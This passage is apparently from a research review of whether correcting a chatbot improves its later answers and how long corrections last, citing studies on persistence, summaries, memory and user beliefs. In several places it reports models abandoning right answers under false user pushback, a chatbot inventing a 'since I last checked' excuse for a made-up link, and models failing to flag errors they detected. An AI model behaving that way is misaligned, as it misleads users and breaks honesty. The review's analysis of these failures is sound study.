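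The gain on dependent questions was much larger than this loss, so the overall effect depends on what the user asks. Let q be the share of later questions that depend on the supplied fact. With the figures from the table, the average change in accuracy is

55.1q − 5.0(1 − q) percentage points

This is positive when q is above about 8%, or one question in twelve. The calculation overstates the benefit of the supplied fact, because the model knew nothing about the invented person beforehand and could only improve on questions about him. A user who moved on to other facts about the canal might ask no dependent questions.

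Tran's retrieval test also included sentences that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. When Tran showed these to models that had answered correctly, only 30% to 78% of those answers stayed right. A correction to the opening date is likewise on topic but doesn't answer the question about the shares. It should do less harm, though, because Tran presented the sentences as evidence for the question being asked, while the correction belongs to an earlier question. Stronger models also seem better at ignoring irrelevant text. In the test by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5 was almost always right when the added statement was unrelated to the question.

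### Mistakes of method, units and interpretation

Some corrections could improve answers to many later questions. Suppose a chatbot says that the Suez Canal is 120 kilometres long, when it is about 120 miles (193 kilometres). The user points out the mix-up and asks how long the Panama Canal is. If the model's weights hold the right length, the correction may stop the chatbot from using the wrong unit again, even though the user has not supplied that length.

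A correction could also improve later answers if the chatbot had misread an instruction or used the wrong formula. In each case, the chatbot would repeat the fault if it weren't corrected, and can do the task once the fault is gone. A wrong date rarely leads to similar errors in later answers, unless it comes from a recurring confusion, such as confusing the start of digging with the opening.

No published experiment seems to have corrected a model's method or units and then counted its errors on new questions. The closest result comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which tracked a signal in a model's internal activity that separates correct from incorrect answers. During a conversation about chakras, in which the model reinforced misleading ideas, the signal shifted away from the correct answers on that topic. The researchers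 then added one exchange in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies, and the model listed what was wrong with them. The signal for questions on the topic then moved much of the way back.

The user in that exchange supplied no facts, yet the change affected several questions at once. This fits the idea that a correction can spread to other questions when it changes how the model uses what it already knows. But the signal is not the same as the answers a user would see. The earlier conversation had also caused the problem, so the review partly undid that damage rather than teaching the model anything new.

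A test by Tran shows that an instruction can affect many answers without improving them. Tran told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. The model then declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but also 62% of those it had got right twice. That would leave about 5 wrong answers and 43 right ones, assuming the right ones did not change. A user who saw only these answers would find the model right about 90% of the time, up from roughly 60%, even though it had learned nothing about the questions.

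Researchers could directly test whether correcting a chatbot's method helps it answer related questions by having it make the same unit error in two conversations. In one, the user would supply only the right figure, and in the other, the user would also explain which unit was wrong. If only the explanation reduced errors on new questions, users would have good reason to expect more from the chatbot after explaining an error than after just supplying the right figure.

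### False corrections and unfounded doubt

A correction can also make a model's answers worse if the user is mistaken or merely doubtful. In arithmetic, unlike in trivia, a user's doubt can prompt the model to work out the right answer itself. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. They followed each answer with one of three questions: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was always wrong.

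The table shows what happened on the solvable problems. The ranges cover the three follow-up questions.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

The first three models almost never abandoned a right answer, but they seldom fixed a wrong one. Their figures for wrong answers are based on few cases, because Claude made only about 50 errors on these problems. The DeepSeek model fixed most of its errors, but only because it reconsidered nearly everything. Since it had solved 95% of the problems at first, asking it "Are you sure?" would make it lose about 41 right answers and gain about 3 for every 100 problems.

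Models did worse when a problem had no solution. The right response was to say so, and GPT-4o abandoned it in 10% to 14% of cases. Phi-4 abandoned it in no more than 4% of cases when the user only expressed doubt, but in 23% when the user suggested the answer 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept nearly all of its right answers to solvable problems, but after the user suggested 36, it gave that answer to 1,127 unsolvable problems.

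Repeated challenges reduce accuracy more. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by challenging their answers to multiple-choice questions up to seven times. By the seventh challenge, accuracy had fallen from 77% to 30% for Claude Haiku and from 49% to 27% for GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29% after the first challenge to 5% after the seventh. Telling Llama not to agree with statements merely because the user had made them did not reliably help. These are older and smaller models, and few users would challenge the same answer seven times.

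By the fourth challenge, Claude Haiku was changing about 50% of its initially wrong answers but only about 10% of its initially right ones. This suggests that a model changes its answer more readily when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. A changed answer is therefore a sign that the first one was unreliable, but it does not show that the new one is right.

Tran's results for Phi-4 fit this pattern. The model got about 60 of 200 trivia questions wrong, and it switched to the right answer on 50 of those when the user supplied it. When the user proposed a false answer instead, Phi-4 gave up only 8 of its roughly 140 right answers. It may be accepting suggestions based on whether they are right, which would make its agreement informative. But the two figures come from different questions, so Phi-4 may instead keep its answer on questions it can answer and accept almost any suggestion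 on the rest. To find out, researchers would have to offer it a second wrong answer on questions it had got wrong.

A model's failure to correct a statement is only weak evidence that it treats the statement as true. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested whether models point out false statements in material they have to work on. Eight models, some of them among the most advanced, didn't point out the errors in 19% to 90% of cases, although internal measurements in some of them suggested that they had detected the errors. If the Suez user asked for a short summary and included a wrong year for the share purchase, the chatbot might repeat that year even if its weights held the right one.

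Users mostly correct a chatbot when it has failed to produce the right answer from its weights, and on such questions it probably has little basis for telling a true correction from a false one. If the user goes on to guess that Britain bought the shares in 1878, a model that reliably gives the year as 1875 will probably object, but one that doesn't may well agree, as it would have with the correct year.

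## Model tests of how long a correction lasts

A user who corrects a chatbot's date for the opening of the Suez Canal will probably assume the correction will hold for the rest of the conversation. If the chatbot goes back to the wrong date, 1859, twenty messages later, the user has overrated it on the question where trusting it seemed safest, and on every question whose answer depends on that date. Models do sometimes go back to something a user has replaced. But in most of the tests that show this, the user's request changed and no fact was corrected, so they are only indirect evidence of how long a correction lasts.

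### Persistence as a curve

Persistence is the share of corrections that a model still follows after a given number of further turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Researchers can also measure the distance from the correction in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. A graph of persistence against distance starts at the share of corrections that work immediately.

On the simplest curve, the same proportion of the remaining corrections survives each turn. If that proportion were 97%, a figure chosen only for illustration, 86% of corrections would be left after five turns, 74% after ten and 54% after twenty. A user who expected the corrected answer to be right every time would overestimate the chatbot on that question by 14 percentage points after five turns and 46 after twenty.

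Very different patterns of failure could produce the same 54%. If the model dropped 46% of corrections on the next turn and none afterwards, users would usually see the failure and could correct it again. If it lost corrections at a steady rate, many failures would come long after users had stopped checking. It is also possible that nearly all corrections hold until a conversation reaches a certain length and nearly all fail after that.

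### How a correction loses its hold

After the correction, the transcript contains two opening dates for the canal, because the chatbot's first reply is still there. Training may also have made the model more likely to give one of them. If it learned to link the opening to 1859, both its training and its old reply make it more likely to give that date again.

The user then asks about the shares, the Panama Canal and perhaps a holiday in Egypt. Each exchange adds text that competes for the model's attention with one short message about 1869.

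When a conversation outgrows the context window, the most text a model can read at once, the model loses the oldest text first, whether or not it matters, as Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test*. Some applications instead replace old turns with a summary, which may mention the topic but leave out the correction. A new chat starts without any of the earlier transcript.

While the correction is still in the model's input, a reminder or better training might help the model follow it. Once the application has cut the correction, someone has to add it again.

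### Competition from the model's earlier answer

A model is harder to correct when its own wrong answer is still in its context. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested this on questions where advice could easily change a model's answer. With the wrong answer in context, a note that gave only the right answer corrected 23.3% of errors, while a note that also gave the reasons corrected 71.4%. Having the earlier answer in context made the answer-only note about 40 percentage points less effective, even after allowing for answers that the model would have changed without advice.

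In Tran's tests, supplying the right answer fixed most errors even with the wrong answer still in the chat, perhaps because the models had given short answers and had little earlier reasoning to draw on. A user who adds that 1859 was the year digging started may therefore have less success with a chatbot that explained its first answer at length.

The same effect can protect a correction once the chatbot has accepted it. When the model could see a right answer it had already given, a bare incorrect note made it abandon that answer only 1.9% of the time, compared with 27.6% when no earlier answer was in view. When the chatbot repeats 1869, it adds the right date to its own side of the transcript, which may help later replies keep using that date.

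*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated user gave the model a school mathematics problem with some wrong numbers and then corrected them one by one. Four small open models got between 59% and 81% of these problems right.

To find out why conversations failed, the researchers took problems that the models could usually solve when they received all the information in one message. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the final reply, though these figures depend on its judgement of what caused each error. The final reply was about as similar to the one before it in good conversations as in bad ones, which suggests that the models built on their earlier work whether or not it was sound.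 The test also differs from the Suez example because the wrong numbers came from the user, whereas in that example the chatbot made the mistake.

Training can reduce this inertia. The researchers rewarded models when their final replies matched what they would have written if given everything at once. On problems with corrected numbers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 67% to 82%, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 84%.

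Models that take actions show a similar pattern. In a maze experiment, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that models with poor opening moves in their context explored poorly later, because they treated their earlier actions as examples to copy.

If the old answer causes the trouble, deleting it should help, and a test with questions about videos supports this. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), removing or hiding the earlier replies of three models, including GPT-4.1, worked about as well as having the user point out the error. Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers did not work, and accuracy for one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. Many chat applications let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, which also removes the wrong reply. The Suez user, for example, could include 1869 in the edited question.

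Deleting everything would also remove useful text. *Where Did We Go Wrong* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method that estimates which of an assistant's earlier interpretations was wrong, then removes only that one or checks it with the user. After a first failure, an assistant using this method needed on average 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges to reach the right answer than with the best alternative tested.

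Errors also cluster in medical conversations based on real patients' questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found that after a wrong answer, the next answer was wrong 35% to 44% of the time. For GPT-5, the rate was 38.6% after a wrong answer and 6.3% after a right one. This may be partly because models carry earlier errors forward, but some patients also ask harder questions than others, so a model that gets one of a patient's questions wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong.

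### Changed requests in longer conversations

The best-known result on long conversations comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which tested instructions given in pieces, not corrections. A simulated user revealed the pieces one at a time. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. (Elsewhere the paper gives the averages as 90% for whole instructions and 65% for pieces, a smaller drop.) The models' ability fell only slightly, but they became much less reliable. They often guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it.

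Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added users who change their minds, for example by asking for a restaurant in New York and then in Brooklyn. They tested newer models, with more encouraging results for simple corrections. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 mathematics problems when each came in a single message, 97.0% after two revised details, and 87.5% after two changes of task. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when the user revealed new details, revised others and changed the task, twice each.

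Four models did worse when the user revealed or revised more details between a change of task and the final question than when the question came straight after the change. Repeating the whole current request at every turn partly restored accuracy. On database questions with two changes of task, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request was given in a single message.

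A replaced detail can also resurface. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and software tool use in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. A simulated user revealed each task bit by bit. In some conversations the user proposed a change and then accepted it, and in others the user rejected the same change after proposing it.

The researchers looked at tasks that a model solved when no change was proposed but failed when one was. After a rejected change, 446 of 748 such errors (60%) contained the rejected detail. After an accepted change, 201 of 649 (31%) contained the detail that the user had replaced. In one example, Greta earns $2,400, puts half of her pay into retirement savings and spends 20% of her pay on a car payment. The user changed the 20% to 21%, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20% and reported $720 left over instead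 of $696.

The accepted change is the closer match to a correction, because new information replaces old. The 31% is a share of errors. Across all 4,140 conversations with an accepted change (ten models on 414 tasks), an old detail turned up in a new error in about 5%. The automatic check also counted details that appeared only in an explanation or a comment, so the old detail may not have caused all of these errors.

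The effect also varied by model. Judging from its results, Claude Sonnet 5 solved about 61% of tasks when nothing changed and 62% after an accepted change, so the Greta example is not typical of that model.

Most importantly, the test covers changed requests more than corrected facts. Changing 20% to 21% sets a different but equally plausible problem, whereas changing 1859 to 1869 tells the model that something it said about the world was false. The model's weights may support either date, but they contain no information about Greta's car.

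### The shape of measured curves

The same study comes closest to measuring how well a correction holds up as a conversation gets longer. After an accepted or rejected change, the researchers added up to four blocks of conversation, each with two questions that clarified the task without changing it. They ran the same test on conversations with no proposed change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four open models solved. The last row shows what that percentage would have been after an accepted change if every block had lowered it by the same proportion as the first.

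| Added blocks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change proposed | 47.6 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Change rejected | 31.4 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| Change accepted | 40.9 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 37.4 |
| Change accepted, with constant loss | 40.9 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 32.9 | 30.6 |

After an accepted change, accuracy dropped early and then stayed roughly level, unlike the constant loss in the illustration. Four blocks of extra conversation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points after an accepted change, but by 8.1 points when the user had proposed none. The extra conversation seems to have made the whole task harder, and the table doesn't show that the models lost track of the change faster than of anything else. Four blocks are only eight user messages, which is too few to show what happens in a long chat.

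Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested much heavier competition. They repeatedly updated the values of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and then asked models for the latest value in each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy therefore drops about as much between 3 and 30 updates as between 30 and 300, so each further update lowers it less than the one before.

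Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant, which shows that the old values themselves lowered accuracy, not just the extra length. Marking most of the old values as outdated barely helped. Accuracy declined gradually when the updates were mixed together, but when they came in strict sequence, the same models' accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

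Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the test with 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. Average accuracy at recalling the latest value fell from about 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. All 39 models were better overall at recalling the first value than the latest, but a user who has just made a correction needs the model to recall the latest. The models almost never made a value up. In 56% of errors, they gave an earlier value from the right category, much as a chatbot might return to 1859.

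A smooth average can also hide abrupt failures in individual sessions. When each category had 200 or more values, a model tended to get either more than 85% or fewer than 5% of the answers in a session right. A user might therefore see most corrections hold in one conversation and nearly all of them fail in another.

Chattaraj and Raj also found large differences between models. They combined accuracy at all levels into a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 on recalling the latest value. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 scored 22, although it was among the best at recalling the first value.

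The Suez chat contains two opening dates, while even the easiest version of this test uses three values, so these results give little reason to expect a single correction to fail. They are more relevant to details that change often, such as the figures in a budget that a user keeps revising.

### Distance and prior knowledge

The strongest models can now find a passage in a very long text. OpenAI's eight-needle test places eight similar items in a long conversation, and the model has to retrieve one of them. The test therefore measures recall over a long distance and, to some extent, despite competing items. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at between 512,000 and a million. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his weblog that, later in the year, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and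 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million.

A million tokens is the length of several long novels, and twenty ordinary chat turns might come to 10,000. So in an everyday conversation, the best models of late 2026 should rarely fail to follow a correction just because it came many turns earlier. Smaller and older models may still have trouble.

Finding a passage is easier than using it, however. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes only 43.9% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passes 41.7%. The medical reasoning may be hard even in a short text, so the low scores may not be due to length. Still, near-perfect recall does not guarantee that a model will apply an old correction when a later question depends on it.

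Prior knowledge is a separate reason a model can lose a correction. In the streams of updates, nothing the model had learned in training favored one value over another, so the errors came from interference between values in the text. A factual correction may also conflict with what the model learned in training, as the false statements did in the tests by Yamin and colleagues. The model might follow such a correction at first, when it is the latest message, and later return to the error. If so, the first corrections to fail would be those of errors the model had learned most firmly.

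No published study seems to have measured how long a factual correction lasts by varying the distance between the correction and a later question. The curves for changed requests and updated values don't show how long the Suez correction would last. An experiment could correct a model's factual errors, add 0, 5, 20 or 80 turns of unrelated conversation, and then ask about the same facts again. It could also compare errors the model makes every time with errors it makes only occasionally, to see how much the model's prior knowledge matters. Deleting the original wrong reply from half of the conversations would show how much that reply affects the results.

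Some of the later questions should assume the old answer, such as which ships used the canal during the American Civil War. A model that gives the right date when asked directly might still answer such a question as if the old date were correct. *STALE* (2026) found this weakness in assistants with saved memories, using 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. Models that recognised an outdated memory did not always apply the new information, and questions that assumed the old information often misled them.

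If a correction stops working because it is too far back in the conversation, the user can repeat it just before the question that needs it. If the model is reverting to what it learned in training, a reminder alone may not be enough, and it should help to add the reason for the correction or a source that confirms it. Neither remedy will help for long if the application later removes the text from the model's context.

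### Summaries and new conversations

When an application shortens a conversation, the correction survives only if the shortened version includes it, as in a summary that reads "the canal opened in 1869 (the user corrected 1859)." If the summary includes only the chatbot's first answer, the error returns and the model has no record that anyone objected.

In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) studied a related problem, in which an error gets into a summary and the user tries to correct it afterwards. In one example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. The model is misled into using $27 as the total for the pens, so it arrives at $55. A summary then replaces the conversation, and the user says where the mistake is without giving the right total.

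The model usually recovered if the summary kept the list of items and dropped the wrong total, but almost never if it kept the total and dropped the items, because the model then had nothing to recalculate from. Both summaries had the same length limit, and adding filler to summaries without the items did not help. When Kwon instructed a weak model to write summaries that kept the items, later corrections worked between 49% and 88% of the time. They worked every time when a leading model wrote the summaries.

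A summary with a wrong conclusion could be worse than no summary. When the summary kept a wrong total but not the items behind it, four of the eight models tested confidently repeated the total, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models declined to answer. But when the models that had declined had to fill in a required field, they gave the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time with the summary in memory, and never with an empty memory.

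This experiment tests whether an error can still be corrected after a summary, not whether an earlier correction survives one. A date is easier to correct than a total, since the user can supply 1869 again. The risk is greater when the user explains a mistake without giving the answer, as with confusing miles and kilometres, because the model then needs the original figures to work out the answer.

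Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often complain of lost context in long sessions. *PersonaForge* (2026) used a keyword search of logged sessions and found about 7,000 corrections of lost context and 316 of invented information. The first category probably covers much more than forgotten corrections, but its size suggests that users often have to tell an agent something twice.

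A correction does not carry over to a new chat. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), four models that rarely refused harmful prompts accepted criticism of their replies in all 6,377 conversations where they received it. In fresh chats on the same day and a week later, they again failed to refuse at least 99% of the time. Part of this result is assumed, on the grounds that separate chats share no text.

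Saved memory can carry a correction or an error into the next chat. When it carries an error, editing the stored note works better than taking the claim back in conversation, according to *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026).

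## What interviews, surveys and chat logs show about users' beliefs

A user who corrects a chatbot's date for the opening of the Suez Canal might think the chatbot will forget the correction when the chat ends, remember it only for that user, or learn it permanently. Interviewers have met people who hold each belief. But they asked mostly about memory and privacy, so their results show what users think happens to a correction, not how much they think it improves the model's other answers.

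### What users think a chatbot remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly well educated, about ChatGPT's saved-memory feature. They had four ideas of how the feature works. The table adds what each idea would imply for the corrected date, which the interviews did not cover.

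| What users think memory is | What they might expect of the corrected date |
|---|---|
| A buffer for one conversation | It holds until the chat ends |
| An addition to the training data | It becomes part of what the model knows, perhaps for everyone |
| Active processing of what the user writes | It lasts if the system picks it out as worth keeping |
| Something they don't understand | Nothing definite |

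Zhang and colleagues give no count for each idea, so it is unclear which is most common. The belief that memory adds to the training data could most easily lead people to overrate a chatbot, since a model's general knowledge comes from training. One participant wondered whether memory meant relabelling old chats and putting them into the model, but this made them worry about privacy, and there is no sign that it made them expect better answers.

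Some participants were nearly right about how memory works. One described it as adding the text of the dialogue to the original question each time, which is close to how an application resends the whole conversation with every message. However, technical knowledge did not guarantee understanding, and an AI researcher in the group had never used the memory feature.

Others had seen memory go wrong. One said ChatGPT kept changing some code to fit their first requirement, until they gave up and started over. Another wanted "a correction mechanism" for wrong memories. People who have had such experiences may well expect too little of a correction.

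In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds. The participants saw ChatGPT's memory as more detailed and accurate than a person's, and thought it didn't forget. Someone who believes this would probably expect a correction to last, although it can be lost from a long chat or left out of a summary. Most participants were also unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them, so they had underestimated how much it keeps or misjudged what it would keep.

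Riemer and Peter, by contrast, reported surprise at how little a chatbot carries over from one chat to the next. Both reactions make sense if people start with a fixed idea of how memory works and then use a product that works differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites research in which most users assumed that sensitive information stays within a single chat. It also cites audits suggesting that ChatGPT saves the vast majority of its memories without the user noticing at the time.

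A user who tells ChatGPT that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 may be certain that it will retain the date permanently, but not expect it to give a better answer about Britain's purchase of shares in the canal company. To find out, interviewers would have to ask how well the user expects ChatGPT to answer specific questions that the user hasn't already answered for it.

### Three routes for a correction

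These beliefs are hard to get right partly because a correction can reach a model in three ways.

| Route | What carries the correction | Which answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The transcript that the model reads | Later answers in the same chat |
| Saved memory | A note that the application adds to later chats | Answers in the same user's later chats |
| Training | Chats that a developer uses as training data | Answers by a later model, to any user |

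Products differ in which routes they use, and the same product can work differently for two people depending on their settings. ChatGPT can use all three, though users can opt out of training. The free chatbot that produced WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations, had no accounts and no memory between chats. But its users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, which other developers could then use for training.

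Saving a user's message as a memory can also change its content, because the note may condense or paraphrase it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) therefore checks whether ChatGPT's memories are faithful to users' own words, partly by having GPT-4o judge whether each memory follows from the conversation.

Of the ways a correction can affect a model, training most resembles learning, but it does not necessarily teach the model the corrected fact. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) extracted about 174,000 pieces of user feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. For their main test, they trained three small models on 8,448 replies that users had praised and did not use any corrections. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models between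 69% and 81.5% of the time, but the original models had not been trained as chatbots, so they were easy to improve on.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) did use the content of negative feedback. They had a stronger model rewrite the replies that users had criticised, taking the criticism into account, and then trained on the new versions. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Both studies measured the general quality of answers, so they cannot show whether a model learned any particular fact from a user.

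The programmer Simon Willison thinks people confuse these routes because chatbots imitate human partners, who constantly learn from what others tell them. In *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024), he reports hearing from people who had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT sessions to "train" a better bot. This is only an anecdote, but these people evidently expected what they told the chatbot to improve its later answers.

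Vocabulary may add to the confusion. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. The participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. All three could mislead the Suez user. "Machine learning" sounds like something that happens during use, the chatbot's repetition of 1869 looks like learning, and a comparison with a student would suggest that the chatbot is now better informed.

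Other comparisons would lead users to a different prediction. In earlier research cited by O'Brien and colleagues in a study of programmers, some users thought an AI assistant worked like a database. Correcting one entry in a database doesn't improve the others, so these users might be right about the shares, but for the wrong reason.

### Mistaken beliefs that survive use

People can discover their mistaken beliefs about a chatbot by using it if those mistakes have visible results. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues looked for users who seemed to assume that the WildChat chatbot had abilities it lacked. They used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, then read the 754 most promising ones themselves and found at least one such assumption in 450 of them.

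The most common assumption was that the chatbot could open web pages (221 conversations). Only eight conversations contained the assumption that it remembered an earlier chat. One user asked it to go on with code "that you and i were working on earlier". Another explained that their laptop had died during a discussion of physics, and the chatbot offered to continue as if it remembered the discussion. In six more conversations, users expected it to know about software released after its training. O'Brien and colleagues call this category "continuous training", but these users did not necessarily think the chatbot was learning from them.

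The very low rate of eight conversations out of more than 11,000 is probably a poor measure of how common the belief is. A user who thinks the chatbot learned something yesterday has no reason to mention it today unless the answer depends on it. The screening will also have missed some cases.

The researchers then checked whether the same internet address produced the same mistaken assumption in more than one conversation. Repeated requests came from 26 (18%) of the 144 addresses with a request that needed web access, but from none of the 62 with a request for an image or other non-text output. A user who asks for a picture and gets text can see at once that the request has failed, whereas a request to summarize a web page may produce a plausible invention. The chatbot explicitly said it could not do something in only about a quarter of the conversations about web access. O'Brien and colleagues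 point out that the difference could also arise if people whose requests visibly failed stopped using the chatbot.

If visibility is what matters, the belief that a correction has taught the chatbot about the whole canal could last a long time. The chatbot will answer the question about the shares with a year, whether or not the year is right. Unless the user looks it up, nothing in the conversation will contradict the belief.

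O'Brien and colleagues also describe an older finding that people using software to generate programs from examples or descriptions tended to believe more information always improves the results. A chatbot user with the same belief would expect a correction to help with later questions, or at least not to hurt. In tests of models, however, extra text has sometimes lowered accuracy.

### How often users correct a chatbot

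Chat logs record what people do, which interviews cannot establish. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in the LMSYS collection and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of these conversations:

| Type of feedback | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for something missing from the answer | 24 |
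| Says the answer is wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 13 |
| Praises the answer | 9 |

Users sent only 31 messages telling the model it was wrong, so at most 14% of the conversations contained a correction in the sense used here. Some of those messages were about a misunderstood request rather than a wrong fact.

Liu and colleagues report a much higher rate, with feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Their definition was equally broad, and most of the feedback was negative. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in 74 of the 108 usable conversations, which inflates the overall figure. Feedback was even more frequent in the other 34, which came from WildChat, but so few conversations allow only a rough estimate.

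Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label a far larger sample, 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others. Users therefore visibly reacted to a failure in about 13% of all conversations.

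The 79% figure may overstate how gullible users are. Most of the conversations were a single question and answer, so there was no later message in which the user could object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no visible reaction fell to 50%. Some users will also have noticed the failure and left. Potts and Sudhof found that newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same questions, but most of their failures were still invisible. That part of the test used only single exchanges with no real user, so it cannot show how people react to newer models.

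Developers object much more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. *PersonaForge* counted sessions instead of turns and found words that signal an error in 38.7% of multi-turn agent sessions.

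These developers had chosen to publish their logs and were probably unusually keen users. They could also run the code and see it fail. Potts and Sudhof likewise found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. How often people correct a model therefore depends heavily on how easily they can check it. The Suez user could correct the opening date because they knew it, but would probably not correct a wrong year for the shares.

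An objection doesn't always mean that the model was wrong, either. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with a view the user had expressed. Language models labelled the conversations and judged whether the chatbot's position was right.

| Chatbot's response to the user's view | Users who pushed back when the chatbot was right | Users who pushed back when it was wrong |
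|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 19% | 24% |
| Agreed | 7% | 12% |

Users reacted more to disagreement than to error. The rates after disagreement apply only to clear cases, since just 8% to 10% of users pushed back in a random sample of 50 challenges. If the Suez user wrongly guesses that Britain bought the shares in 1878 and the chatbot agrees, the table suggests the user is unlikely to question it.

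### What users do after an error

People most often correct a chatbot by sending a follow-up message, which leaves the mistake in the transcript. In a survey for *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they typically do this, 35.3% said they edit an earlier message, and 23.5% said they restart the conversation. Participants could choose more than one method. These percentages could come from as few as 17 people, so the exact values mean little.

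Liu and colleagues used a scoring model to compare chatbots' replies before and after negative feedback in the LMSYS chats. When the scoring model had the feedback in its input, it scored the later reply higher only 58% of the time. Many users who correct a chatbot therefore see no clear improvement even in the next message, which should make them less likely to think that it has learned. These chatbots date from 2023, and current ones probably respond better.

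Some users test a chatbot after it makes a mistake. The thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) identifies 24 WildChat conversations in which users recognised a factual error and pursued it over several messages, and analyses excerpts from six in detail. Users contradicted the chatbot, complained to it, asked whether it had made the answer up, and asked it questions they already knew the answers to. A Suez user might, for example, ask who built the canal before relying on the chatbot for the year of the share purchase.

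This is the opposite of assuming that a correction has fixed everything. But Erdal searched for messages that reported trouble and for repeated apologies by the chatbot, so the sample over-represents conversations that went badly. It would not include a user who corrected a date, received thanks and moved on, yet that kind of correction is the most likely to leave a user with too high an opinion of the chatbot.

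The thesis takes its title from a user who had asked several times for a working link to a laptop's support page. The chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. An excuse like this could protect the chatbot's reputation by making an invented answer look merely outdated.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether people who engage with a model's answers also check them more. It covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

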